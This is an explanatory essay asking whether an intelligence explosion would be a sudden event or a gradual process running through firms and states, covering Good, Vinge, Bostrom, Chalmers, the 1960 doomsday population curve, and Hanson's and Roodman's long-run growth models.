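# Is the intelligence explosion a single event or an ongoing process through firms and states?

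## What is being asked when people ask whether the intelligence explosion is an event or a process?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which greater intelligence is used to produce still greater intelligence, at a rising pace. The phrase comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965. People usually picture a computer that becomes good enough at designing computers to improve itself, then uses its new abilities to improve itself again, and so on until it surpasses every human. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement. In this picture the explosion is an event, because it happens in one machine and has a beginning that someone could in principle date.

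On another view, an intelligence explosion doesn't require such a machine, because corporations, states, markets and scientific communities already solve problems that no individual could. They have been getting better at it for centuries, and AI is their newest means of doing it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who work in a Google research team, defend a version of this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They count the growth of primate social groups, the arrival of language, and the spread of writing, law and bureaucracy as earlier intelligence explosions. They argue that each produced a new social unit of thought, while individual brains stayed much the same. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't need to understand what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working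 with an even larger number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and they say it is "already here".

Whether one expects an event or a process affects whom one watches and when one acts. Someone who expects an event will watch the few laboratories with the strongest models and want safeguards in place beforehand, because there may be no time afterwards. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, compared the onset of a very fast transition to an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning. Someone who expects a process will also watch ordinary firms and government departments, and will see no reason to wait for a starting signal. Evans and colleagues complain that the single-machine picture leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They prefer work on institutions,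 such as an AI system in a labour department that audits private companies' hiring software. People who wait for an alarm may fail to act during a gradual change, and people who trust in gradual change may have no plan for a sudden one.

### Good's argument

The event picture rests largely on one short piece of reasoning, which Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out in a few sentences. Taken apart, it runs like this:

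1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

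The idea predates the paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, reports that Good described the same mechanism in 1959 and that the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Good added the loop, in which the design work produces a better designer.

Two of the steps assume more than they seem to. The definition in step 1 compares the machine with one person, but hardly anyone designs an advanced machine alone. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers, and that a modern chip factory could cost more than $2 billion. A machine might outperform each of those engineers at everything and still be less capable than all 400 together with their factory. Running several hundred copies of the machine may well solve this,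 but then a staff of machines is improving itself, which moves the argument some way towards the organisational picture.

The other weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Even if a machine can design a better one, the new machine may be only slightly better, or may take a long time to design. If each generation added only half the improvement of the one before, the total gain would never reach twice the first gain, no matter how many generations followed. An explosion requires gains that stay large, or intervals between them that shrink fast enough. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but in those sentences he gave no argument about the size or timing of the gains.

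Good had said more a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with the intelligence of a human baby would then be a matter of much greater expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. The builders would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, which Good explained in a note as development far faster than had ever occurred in any science. This is a claim about pace, and his example of giant strides every month in medicine describes very quick progress that still takes place over months. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

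In the same essay, Good thought it economical for the machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine, with an advantage over human committees, which have to use "the slow medium of speech". If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He also wondered in a note whether a brain with too many neurons might become unbalanced, "just as business organisations and countries can be too large", though he thought other explanations of human limits more acceptable. So Good, who made the single-machine argument, was already thinking about machines and organisations in the same terms. The 1965 argument also did not strictly need a machine that rewrites itself, only a line of machines that each design the next. The idea of self-improvement appeared in 1962, as a way round the problem that a selfish machine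 might not wish to design its own replacement.

### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

"Singularity", the other common word for all this, has a different origin. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article, which the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed in May 1958. In the draft, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These trends seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and he did not say which of them had put it that way. Just before this, he reported von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about science. In this passage, the singularity is a future point in the history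 of civilisation as a whole, and there is no mention of superhuman machines.

Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted both von Neumann and Good, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intelligence, without which there would only be a glut of technical riches. He argued that natural selection tests solutions slowly, in the world, while people can run through "what if" cases in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would, he thought, be as far ahead of people as people are of the lower animals. The analogy with evolution is good for problems that thought alone can settle, but weaker for those that require building a factory or waiting for the result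 of a trial.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, along with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that one may reasonably call the users superhuman;
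- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the route through "awake" computers is Good's. The network route includes the users, and the last two start from human beings. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely an easier route than AI alone, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. One of the projects he proposed was to use local computer networks to make human teams more effective than their members, and to regard such a team as a "combination organism". He thought that the worldwide Internet, as a joint tool of people and machines, was progressing fastest of all and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Evans and colleagues argued something close to this thirty-three years later.

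On speed, though, Vinge still described an event. He wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and might surprise the researchers who set it off as much as anyone else. One of his own examples is slightly at odds with this. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If so, a human and a machine working together had passed the best unaided people on that measure by 1993 without starting an intelligence explosion, so beating individuals at a test is evidently not enough to start one.

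### What counts as superintelligence

Much depends on what counts as a superintelligence, the supposed end point of the explosion. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance across almost all cognitive tasks. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. He left open what it was made of, so a group of networked computers could qualify, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

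His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a finer division. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and does best at tasks that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that human beings in practice cannot do at all, as human beings can do work that other animals cannot.

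The forms perform differently even on ordinary tasks. According to the summary, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one.

Bostrom does not count corporations and states as superintelligent, though they plainly resemble the collective form. As AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains, he reserves "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group. Under the definition in his book, such a system must vastly outperform every existing collective or other thinking system across many very general domains. The baseline is the early twenty-first century, and Bostrom allows that present-day humanity might come near to superintelligence by the standard of the Pleistocene, when the first humans lived.

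This is a reasonable way to define a term for a book about the future, but it has a consequence for the title question. With a bar that starts from today's organisations, superintelligence is something that has not happened yet, whatever those organisations can do. With a bar set at one human being, or at the humanity of some earlier age, a good part of the growth may lie in the past. Some of the disagreement over whether the explosion has started is therefore about the yardstick, and no discovery about AI would settle that part. (Whether organisations count as intelligent in their own right, or even as a kind of AI already, is a separate dispute.)

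The book also says that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they are good at different things. *SRG 4*, a summary of an earlier chapter from the same reading group, lists organisations among the book's paths to superintelligence, although Bostrom expected most of the paths to lead to machine superintelligence anyway. A company full of people that builds a fast and original machine would be an example of one form producing another. The two sides disagree about whether to call that the start of an explosion or the latest stage of a long one.

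### Place, shape and timing

"Event or process?" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is where the growth happens. It is local if one project pulls away from the rest, and distributed if many firms and states advance together. It could also happen within a single firm, which is a scale between a single system and the whole economy. In the volume of debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and Sotala, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company named UberTool that makes tools and uses them to make better tools, so the improvement loop runs through a business and its staff. The philosopher Vinding considers the whole economy in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argues that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run short of hardware and energy, so the real question is whether the economy can explode.

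Another is what shape the growth has. The usual term here is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Vinge in 2005 called it soft if the transition takes years, perhaps with its beginning and end open to debate, and hard if it takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", without obvious precursors. How long a takeoff lasts is not quite the same as whether it contains a discontinuity, a jump far above what the earlier trend would have produced. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and no year in the ten breaks the trend. (Some growth formulas go further and reach infinity at a finite date.)

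The last is whether it has begun. The writers discussed so far give different combinations of answers.

| | Place | Shape | Begun at the time of writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A line of machines, each designed by the last | Explosive | No; more likely than not before 2000 |
| Ulam, on the talk with von Neumann | Technology and human life as a whole | Acceleration towards a break | The acceleration, yes |
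| Vinge, 1993 | Computers, networks or enhanced people | A runaway, perhaps within days | No; expected between 2005 and 2030 |
| Evans and colleagues, 2026 | A society of people and AI agents | Growth like that of a city | Yes |

Popular accounts describe the intelligence explosion either as a sudden future event in one machine or as a gradual process that involves everybody and lasts for centuries. The number of participants, the speed and the timing need not go together in these ways. In Vinge's network route, growth is both distributed and abrupt. It involves millions of computers and their users, with no laboratory in the lead, yet Vinge thought that if networks were widespread enough, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". A regulator who watched only the leading AI project would miss this kind of growth.

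For the reverse case, suppose, with invented figures, that the capacity of a firm like UberTool grows by 30 per cent a year while the economy around it grows by 3 per cent. After five years the firm is a little under four times its original size, which is impressive but not unheard of. After twenty it has grown about a hundred times as much as everything else. This growth is confined to one firm, and it is perfectly smooth. One could date the start of the explosion to the firm's first year or to the year in which its rivals could no longer catch up, and the growth curve would look the same at either date.

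## Does the word "singularity" imply a sudden break at a particular date?

Most of the meanings that writers on AI give the word "singularity" don't imply a sudden break at a particular date. The word suggests one because mathematicians use it for a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, has a singularity at x = 0, because it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Only one kind of formula gives both a break and a date, and no physical process can follow such a formula to the end.

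### The meanings in use

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three senses of the word. Loosely, it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Strictly, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers himself used a middle sense, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He argued that human-level AI would come within centuries, AI above the human level within decades of that, and superintelligence within further decades, unless war, a ban or loss of interest prevented it. A transition lasting forty years would still count as a singularity in his sense. In a later reply to his commentators, also called *The Singularity*, he defined a singularity as a "rapid increase" to superintelligence, without mentioning infinity or a date.

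In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted people who talk about a singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The accelerating-change school, which includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology helps produce more technology, so progress keeps speeding up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can forecast fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. These forecasts give dates for milestones along a smooth curve, with no sudden break.

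Vinge belongs to the event-horizon school. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play at its level. The horizon lies wherever a forecaster's knowledge runs out, so it moves when the forecaster learns more, and nothing needs to happen there. Vinge gave a range of years, but he based it largely on the steady trend in computer hardware, which is how the accelerating-change school reasons.

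The third school is that of Good and Yudkowsky himself. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This arithmetic gives a reason to expect suddenness. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 others, a single improvement leads to ten in total, including itself, and the process dies out. At 0.99, the total is a hundred. Above 1, the process continues until something stops it. A small change near the threshold could therefore turn a modest gain into a runaway process, and Vinge's imaginary researchers, who protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters", would have crossed it without noticing. But the threshold is not tied to a date, and someone would have to measure the ratio to know how close it was.

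Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three schools together, although their strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is forecasting what the event-horizon school considers unforecastable. They are also assuming a pace of progress that the intelligence-explosion school expects faster minds to exceed.

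*Against the singularity hypothesis* includes a break in its definition of the hypothesis, which has three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. But a discontinuity in history need not be sudden. Farming divides human history in two, and it took thousands of years to spread. Even the arrival of superhuman minds has a date only if there is a sharp test for it, and Chalmers allowed that there may be no sharp borderline between AI that exceeds the most intelligent human and AI that doesn't.

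### Three growth laws

The strict meaning, which involves an infinity, is easiest to understand from equations. Let I be a system's intelligence on some scale, starting at I = 1, and let dI/dt be how much I grows per year.

- **dI/dt = c.** Outside engineers add the same improvement every year. The result is a straight line, I = 1 + ct.
- **dI/dt = kI.** A system that is twice as intelligent improves itself by twice as much per year. The result is an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals forever and has no special date.
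- **dI/dt = kI².** A system that is twice as intelligent improves itself by four times as much per year. The solution is I = 1/(1 − kt), and it becomes infinite when t reaches 1/k.

Growth under the squared law is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises with size and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. When c and k are both 0.05 a year, the three laws start at the same pace and then diverge.

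| Year | dI/dt = c | dI/dt = kI | dI/dt = kI² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 1.95 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |

The hyperbolic curve doubles after ten years, again after five, then after two and a half, so that infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The only break comes at year 20. Before then, the curve rises without a jump, and its growth rate also climbs smoothly, from 5 per cent a year at the start to 20 per cent in year 15. Someone living in year 15, or on the first day, could work out the date of the break, because the time left is always one divided by the current growth rate.

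The date is also sensitive to the exponent on I. Any exponent greater than 1 produces an infinity, but a small error in estimating the exponent could shift the predicted date by generations. With the same k, an exponent of 1.5 puts the infinity in year 40, and an exponent of 1.1 puts it in year 200.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula has to fail before year 20. If growth instead slows as I approaches a ceiling of 100, so that dI/dt = kI²(1 − I/100), the infinity disappears but a very fast stretch remains. The system takes about eighteen and a half years to get from 1 to 10, less than three more to get from 10 to 90, and then levels off. Growth is fastest shortly before year 21. That moment would fit an old definition of the singularity that Yudkowsky mentions, the time when technology develops fastest, though he thought the definition uninteresting because nothing follows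 from it.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Good's argument about machines that design machines needs a premise that Chalmers isolated and called the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. After 49 such steps, the newest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer.

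Chalmers thought this was the most crucial assumption in the argument, and perhaps the most promising one for an opponent to attack. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if intelligence correlates poorly with the ability to design machines, or if returns diminish. Good's line of machines would stall, for instance, if each gain were half the previous one. In Chalmers's example the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and compounded they level off about 21 per cent above the starting point.

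He answered that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps fewer than a hundred. This weaker claim is sensible, but the argument now depends on how returns behave over those steps, which nobody can work out from the definition of intelligence.

Chalmers also admitted that the argument depends on the scale. For any measure of intelligence on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. In the hyperbolic example, plotting 1 − 1/I instead of I gives a straight line that rises by 0.05 a year. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that roughly match our ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also restated it without the word "intelligence". This version requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of that same ability, and that other abilities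 people care about rise along with it. An explosion could then occur in some capacities and not in others. He found it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

Even if the premise is true, it determines only how many steps there are. At two years a step, forty-nine steps take ninety-eight years, and growth is exponential at about 5 per cent a year. At a month a step, they take about four years. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the steps keep getting shorter. Chalmers found an argument for this in a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 one by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of the designers' work, and that the designers are themselves computers. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because they now work twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the infinite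 series is over in four years. Chalmers pointed out that physical limits would eventually stop this, but he thought human brains were unlikely to be close to those limits, so the process might go far beyond us first.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

One singularity was given an exact date, but it concerned human population rather than machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

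Their reasoning is relevant to superintelligence because it is an argument from collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems together. In most species, crowding slows growth. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that the reverse may be true of creatures that can communicate. Such creatures form coalitions until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population then grows faster because it copes better. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the model as dN/dt = aN¹⁺ᵏ and gives a best fit of k close to 1, so growth is roughly proportional to the square of the population.

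The fitted formula is N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ⁰·⁹⁹, where N is the number of people and τ is the years left until 2026.87. That date is in mid-November 2026, but the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for the middle of 1960, close to the real figure of about 3 billion, but 28.6 billion for the middle of 2020, when the real figure was 7.8 billion. Even if the infinity is moved five and a half years later to allow for the margin of error, the formula still gives about 15 billion for 2020. Under the formula, the doubling time should always be about half the time remaining before the infinity. (The paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its own exponent gives 0.50.)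 Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The formula did well for three decades. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose retrospective essay is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that it beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. It began to falter only around 1993, because the population growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, at about the time the paper came out. A month before the predicted date, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion, growing far more slowly than when von Foerster was writing. By then, people in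 dozens of countries were worried about too few births.

The failure should make anyone cautious about dates from fitted curves. The formula fitted two thousand years of data with a typical error of 7 per cent, but that did not make it reliable for the next 66 years. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they estimated their own error at about ten years. This convergence shows only that the same law had held so far. They also ran the formula backwards, for fun, and dated the first human being to 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Birchenall describes an observer in 200 BCE who extends the trends of the Neolithic and expects today's population by the year 1000.

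Population growth stopped reinforcing itself because people who could support more children chose to have fewer, so the uneventful day is not evidence against self-reinforcing growth in general. The paper had proposed something similar as a remedy, a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts today's rate at slightly less than half that of 1960. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected societies to regulate themselves. The doomsday may have been a joke, but von Foerster and his two coauthors defended their mathematics in earnest when critics wrote to *Science* to call it absurd.

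Alexander (2019) argues more specifically, in *1960*, that more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people, until population growth slowed and broke the loop. He suggests that AI might restore it by turning money directly into researchers. That conjecture is about a different quantity, so the population figures for 2026 can't confirm it or rule it out. They do show the value of watching the links in the loop, since anyone who had watched birth rates would have known decades in advance that nothing would happen on the predicted date.

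### Szabo's objection

The computer scientist Nick Szabo thinks the idea of a singularity is incoherent, though he accepts that computers help to improve computers and that growth may speed up for a time. He argues that computation needs particles, and the number within reach can grow at most with the cube of time, so every curve that looks exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had called the singularity a period rather than a point, and Szabo asks why it should then be called a singularity. He also argues against defining it by unpredictability, since the stock market and much of the weather are always unpredictable, and few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read.

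He is right about the name. A period of fast growth has no singular point, and people who mean Good's mechanism can just say "intelligence explosion". The physical argument is a weaker objection. Every S-curve has a steep part, and we can't infer from a ceiling how fast growth will be below it, as the example with a ceiling of 100 shows.

The best reply on unpredictability is that weather and markets vary within known limits. We can't say what the temperature will be in Paris on a given day next summer, but we know it won't be 200 degrees. Vinge claimed that these limits would disappear, so that a forecaster could not say whether human beings would still exist, or whether an economy would double in decades or in weeks. That is much deeper ignorance than a stockbroker's, but it isn't total, because a weak chess player who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict quite safely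 that Deep Blue will win.

Szabo's historical examples are harder to answer. If a singularity is a change that earlier people could not have imagined, then mass literacy was one and language was a greater one, though neither was sudden. People who use the word in Vinge's sense have to explain why the next such change should be the first to happen quickly. The horizon alone doesn't explain this, so they also need an argument about growth.

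### Sudden to whom?

How abrupt a change seems depends partly on how fast the observer thinks. Take the hyperbolic example again, and suppose that I also measures the designers' speed of thought, so that at I = 20 they do twenty years of work in one of our years. Suppose too that they improve by a steady 5 per cent for each year of their own time. Measured in our years, their intelligence then follows exactly the squared law. By our year 19 they have worked for about sixty of their own years. Over the next eleven months or so, we see their intelligence rise tenfold, from 20 to 200, while they experience another forty-six years of the same 5 per cent growth. They never reach our year 20, because infinitely many of their own years come before it.

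This doesn't require fast thinking. An outsider who checked the same curve only in years 10 and 19 would see a leap from 2 to 20, while someone who checked every month until year 19 would never see a monthly rise of much more than 8 per cent. If a laboratory improved its models every week but released them once a year, its staff would see gradual progress and its customers would see sudden jumps.

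## Did an intelligence explosion already happen in the industrial revolution?

If a singularity is a change that earlier people could not have imagined, it may have already happened. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". He called the idea a semi-crank pet notion, and his only argument was a list of six things that people expect of a singularity, with "Check" written after each.

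### Shalizi's list and DeLong's history

The list begins with exponential but unpredictable growth of technology, and a disorienting transformation of human ecology, mentality and social organisation. Both are easy to grant for a century that began with sailing ships and ended with aircraft. The third item is the annihilation of the old constraints of space and time. After 1866 a telegraph cable carried messages across the Atlantic in minutes, while a steamship took more than a week. The embrace of "the fusion of humanity and machines" is a weaker match. Factory hands had to keep pace with machines, but Vinge had in mind a fusion of thought, and machines like the power loom did not help people think.

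Shalizi's other two items concern organisations. The first is the creation of vast, inhuman systems of information processing, communication and control, by which he meant the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, public or private. In the second, he said that these networks have an implacable drive to expand. He chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too anthropomorphic for systems that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating".

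By that description, the nineteenth century had a singularity but perhaps no intelligence explosion. The list fits the loose sense of "singularity" that Chalmers set aside. It doesn't include Good's loop, and its only item about information processing concerns systems that Shalizi declined to call intelligent in the usual sense.

Shalizi gave no reason for saying the industrial revolution was over by 1918, and his later work with the political scientist Henry Farrell implies that it continued long after that. Their essay *Behold the AI shoggoth*, in *The Economist*, described large language models as younger cousins of markets and bureaucracies. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay of theirs published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution".

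The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) argued in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, and a historian needed a span of perhaps 500 years to see it change. From about 1750, economic change became the main force in history. In his account, the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns into which the world is likely to grow. He thought the transformation was only half made, since just a tenth of the world's people then lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year.

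DeLong has since put more weight on 1870. In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, he named globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation as three things that emerged around then. He told an interviewer that the laboratory "rationalized and routinized" the discovery of technologies, and that the corporation did the same for their deployment (quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Technological Progress After 1870*). If progress had continued at its earlier pace, he said, today's population might have the living standards of 1870. The laboratory was an invention that raised the rate of invention, so its emergence comes closer to an intelligence explosion than anything on Shalizi's list.

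### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson looked for quantitative evidence of the change that Shalizi and DeLong described. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he took DeLong's estimates of world product, the total value of everything the world produces, and replaced the oldest ones with newer population estimates that reach back to two million BCE. This gave him 54 data points.

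Hanson treated history as a few modes of growth, each with a fixed doubling time. In the simplest version, world product is the sum of the modes. All of them exist from the start, but a fast one begins as a negligible part of the total and goes unnoticed until it is large enough to dominate. He chose the starting sizes and doubling times to minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally in 5000 BCE and in 1950.

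The sum fit well only with four modes, one of which had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only to smooth the transition to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three modes that combined an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). A large a makes the transition abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for the same land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which improved farming as well as drawing workers away from it.

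| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Doubling time, preferred version | Start of dominance, sum of four | Start of dominance, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 BCE | 4856 BCE |
| Unexplained | 58 years | none | 1730 | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903 | 2020 |

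The two versions agree closely about foraging and farming but differ by more than a century on when industry took over, although they describe the same data with the same number of adjustable parameters. Any date for the industrial "event" estimated from the growth record therefore depends largely on the choice of formula.

In Hanson's preferred version, each growth mode doubled more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next step were of similar size, world product would double every one to three weeks, and Hanson thought such a change likely within a century. This projection rests on two or three past transitions. He also tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicted 35-fold growth for the twentieth century, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold.

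More recent figures show that output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the fitted doubling times imply growth of about 2.4-fold in the sum of four and about 2.7-fold in the preferred version. Nineteen years is a short part of a two-million-year series, so the shortfall is weak evidence, but the preferred version required growth to keep speeding up in exactly these years, and it didn't.

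### Roodman's curve with shocks

The economist David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a single law for the whole period. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) set out a model that in simplified form is

growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + a random shock,

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a steady background rate of decay. The exponent B measures how strongly growth responds to size. At B = 0 growth is exponential, any positive B makes it hyperbolic, and B = 1 gives the squared law that von Foerster's population curve nearly followed.

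The shocks are Roodman's main addition. Because growth depends on the level of output, a plague that cuts output also slows later growth, and an early invention of the wheel speeds it up. He chose the parameters that made the observed series most probable, taking each value as the starting point for the next. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling output therefore raises the reinvestment part of the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

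Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. It puts the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this calculation assumes that the equation has the right form, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. The median date also depends on the data. When Roodman included estimates back to a million BCE, it became 2060 with yearly figures after 1950, or 2041 with ten-yearly figures. When he ended the original series in 2000 instead of 2019, it was 2031, 16 years earlier.

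Roodman concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and may soar or collapse, though he did not expect infinite output. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output accelerates toward an explosion but then falls to zero.

Roodman's curve bears on Shalizi's claim because it can be used to test whether the nineteenth century broke with earlier growth. On a graph with suitably stretched axes, world output since 10,000 BCE lies close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations. But the nineteenth century still looks like a break with the past. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories, and the values for 1870 and 1913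 were also above the 90th. If the model were right, the chance of three results that high in a row would be about one in a thousand. The four values since 1990 are all unusually low by the same test.

### How much the ancient figures can bear

All the figures before about 1500 in these series are close to guesswork. Many come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane calls the atlas's pre-1500 figures little more than guesses for most countries. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

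Estimates of early output also rest on assumptions, since nobody recorded incomes in 5000 BCE. Roodman set income at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE, and for later gaps he assumed that it rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person in his series dips between 1300 and 1400, though historians think Europeans grew richer after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land. He tested the effect of bad data by shrinking or inflating all the figures, the oldest ones most, and the projected explosion moved only to 2050 or 2043. This shows that a consistent bias would barely move the projected date, but not that growth sped up between the first farmers and 1500, the period that distinguishes a long acceleration from a late jump.

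Garfinkel found almost no evidence that the modern rise in growth continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition around the industrial revolution fitted the data at least as well. Roodman replied that this argument was mostly against B = 1, while any B above zero leads to infinity. But he conceded that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal debate when the data are so bad, and that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

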